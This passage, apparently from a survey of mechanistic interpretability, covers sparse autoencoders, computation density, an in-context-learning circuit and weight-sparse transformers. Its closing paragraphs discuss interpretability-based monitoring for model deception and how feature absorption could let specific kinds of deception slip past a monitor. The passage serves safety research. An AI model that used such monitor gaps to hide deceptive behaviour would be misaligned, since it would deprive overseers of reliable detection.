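| 8 (the true number) | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |

Halving the number of active features made the match worse, while doubling it made little difference, which fits the pattern in the artificial data. Even with the right number, the SAE's features matched poorly, though its reconstruction error was only about 4%. A small error and a short list therefore don't guarantee that the SAE has found the vectors the model uses. Transcoders did better in every setting tested, probably because they have to reproduce how the MLP turns inputs into outputs.

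If a description is too long, it is safer to keep a dictionary with a high L0 and drop the features with the least influence than to retrain the dictionary with a lower L0. Dropping features doesn't change what the remaining ones mean, and an ablation test can measure what the shorter list has lost.

### How much of the network one prediction needs

Even with perfect features, a description can be too short because many parts of the network contribute to the answer. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) estimates how many parts a prediction needs in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It treats each vector that flows into the residual stream as an edge in a graph, with one edge for every attention head and pair of tokens, one for every MLP and token, and one for each activation that passes on unchanged. For a 100-token prompt, a model with 32 layers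 and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges.

To find a small subgraph, the researchers start at the last token in the last layer and work backwards. At each step, they add the available edge whose vector makes up the largest share of its target's input. They stop at a chosen size, set all the other edges to zero and compare the new prediction with the original. They do this at 26 sizes for several thousand short passages.

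About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1% recovered the most likely tokens that together make up 40 to 60% of the probability. Each additional share of the probability required roughly ten times as many edges. In the 100-token example, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000.

So the computation is sparse if the description only has to explain the top answer, but much less sparse if it has to explain the full distribution. Even 5,000 edges are far too many to read comfortably. The smallest subgraphs mostly captured shallow statistics, such as word frequency, and used many of the same components on every input. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the most frequent fifth of the components accounted for about 80% of the edges at the 0.1% size. A very small graph may therefore mainly describe what the model does on any text, like the circuits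 Li and Subramani found to be important but not specific to a task.

The percentages are rough guides. The search is a heuristic that may not find the smallest subgraph, so the true requirement may be lower. Each edge also carries a whole vector, so a graph of individual features could be larger or smaller. Models needed more edges when they were uncertain about the next word or when the word was rare, so a cut-off that suits one prompt may be too strict for another.

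### A behaviour that no small set of heads explains

Some behaviours depend on many components that each contribute a little. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models learn a made-up labelling rule from examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt may contain twelve sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each complaint. The model then has to label a new sentence.

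In Qwen3-4B, about 20 attention heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence into the activation at the label that follows it. In later layers, about 90 "reader" heads attend to labels whose sentence type matches that of the new sentence and copy them. Another two dozen "brake" heads suppress the most recent label so that the model doesn't just repeat it.

The researchers measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, but removing any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing 24 brakes together raised the margin by 1.39 nats, but removing any one of them raised it by at most 0.13.

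No head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so if the heads produce a margin of 1.3 nats, at least seven of them must contribute (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). When the researchers changed the type of the new sentence, it took 14 heads to account for half of the change in the answer and 46 to account for 80%.

Gao and Gao tested whether a few readers would be enough if their outputs were stronger. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The 17 readers must therefore supply information that the other three lack.

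They then kept the outputs of only the named heads at the final position, replaced those of the other heads there with values from similar prompts, and left the rest of the prompt's computation unchanged. The table shows the resulting margins in nats, calculated from the changes they report.

| Heads kept, out of 1,152 | Simple labels such as "foo" | Rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
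| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A similar number of random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads clearly do better than random ones, but they keep only half to three fifths of the full model's margin. With 189 heads, the margin is more than twice the full model's, because the omitted heads mostly oppose the answer. Gao and Gao consider this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but it poorly matches how strongly the full model prefers the answer.

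A list of heads is long and still inexact, while the explanation in words takes only a paragraph. It can be this short because the heads in each group do similar work, so the group can be described by what it reads and writes. For two sentence types, for example, all the writing heads use a single direction. However, the explanation's claims about each group need separate tests.

One such claim shows how a compact rule can fail outside the cases used to find it. Gao and Gao predicted how much attention a reader pays to the matching labels with the formula

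attention = n × eᴸ / (n × eᴸ + (N − n) + C)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, n is the number that match, L is how strongly the head favors matching labels, and C covers everything else that draws its attention. With values fitted on twelve-example prompts, the formula also worked with only one example per label, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama 3.2 3B. With 18 examples, the errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. Each head's total attention to the matching labels was nearly fixed. For one head, it was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine.

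### Models trained to have small circuits

If existing models are hard to describe briefly, researchers can train new ones that are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

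The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

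The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second neuron's output to copy its kind to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing brackets shows that such a description can predict new behaviour. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The researchers tested this, and the model failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the circuit was informative about them too.

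A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. However, Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in more complex tasks.

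Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

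They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model, but they suggest a way to use sparse models without replacing capable ones.

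Korznikov and colleagues limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, which seems to cost less. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly

loss = 1.696 × (MLP width)^−0.038 × (active neurons)^−0.015

where the width is a multiple of the size of the residual stream. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide compensates for this. Their main model has eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss. But all of these models are tiny and know only children's stories, so it is unclear whether the formula holds for models that need broad knowledge or complex reasoning.

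To see how short a description of one prediction could be, researchers looked for circuits of MLP neurons on 16 prompts. They measured faithfulness as the probability of the right word with only the circuit kept, divided by its original probability, and completeness as the same ratio with only the circuit removed. With 20 neurons, mean faithfulness was 1.01 and median completeness was 0.12, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. However, the results varied widely between prompts.

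| Predicted word | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "better" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "eat" | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| "mirror" | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| "door" | 0.91 | 0.71 |

For the sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons alone reproduced 96% of the model's probability for "mirror". Removing those three still left 91% of it, so the model has other ways to predict the word. In five of the 16 cases, removing the 20 neurons left more than a fifth of the probability. Redundancy can therefore make a short description incomplete, even in a model designed to have short descriptions.

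### When a sparse description is still too long to read

A sparse description can still be very long. A network's weights store what it learned in training, and there is no obvious reason why a full explanation of its behaviour should take much less space than the weights do. For a 10-terabyte model, an explanation of that size would be as long as about ten million novels. If using human concepts made it a hundred times shorter, it would still be as long as 100,000 novels.

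Even a description of a single prompt can be too long. Gao and colleagues spent about one working day interpreting each circuit they studied by hand, and the circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. At that rate, interpreting the 5,000 connections that may be needed to recover one word in a large model would take over two years. The two kinds of connection are not directly comparable, but the difference is so large that faster reading alone wouldn't make up for it.

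Gao and colleagues expect that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and that people may need AI systems to interpret them. They also raise the possibility that such models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. The in-context learning study found a simple mechanism behind a long list of heads, but the task it studied was also simple.

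The main reply to this objection is that many uses require only a small part of the full explanation. To check whether a model is being deceptive, for example, one might need to recognise only the parts involved in deception. If these made up a millionth of the 10-terabyte model, their share of the manual would be about as long as ten novels, or a tenth of a novel if human concepts shortened it a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest training a sparse counterpart of a capable model only on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception or refusals.

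This makes the reading manageable, but only if researchers can find the relevant part and that part covers all the relevant cases. Absorption is a serious problem because a feature labelled "deception" might be inactive on a particular kind of deception when a more specific feature is active instead, just as the "starts with S" feature was inactive on "short". Someone who monitored only the general feature would miss those cases, so they would also need to search for more specific features and test them on varied examples of deception.
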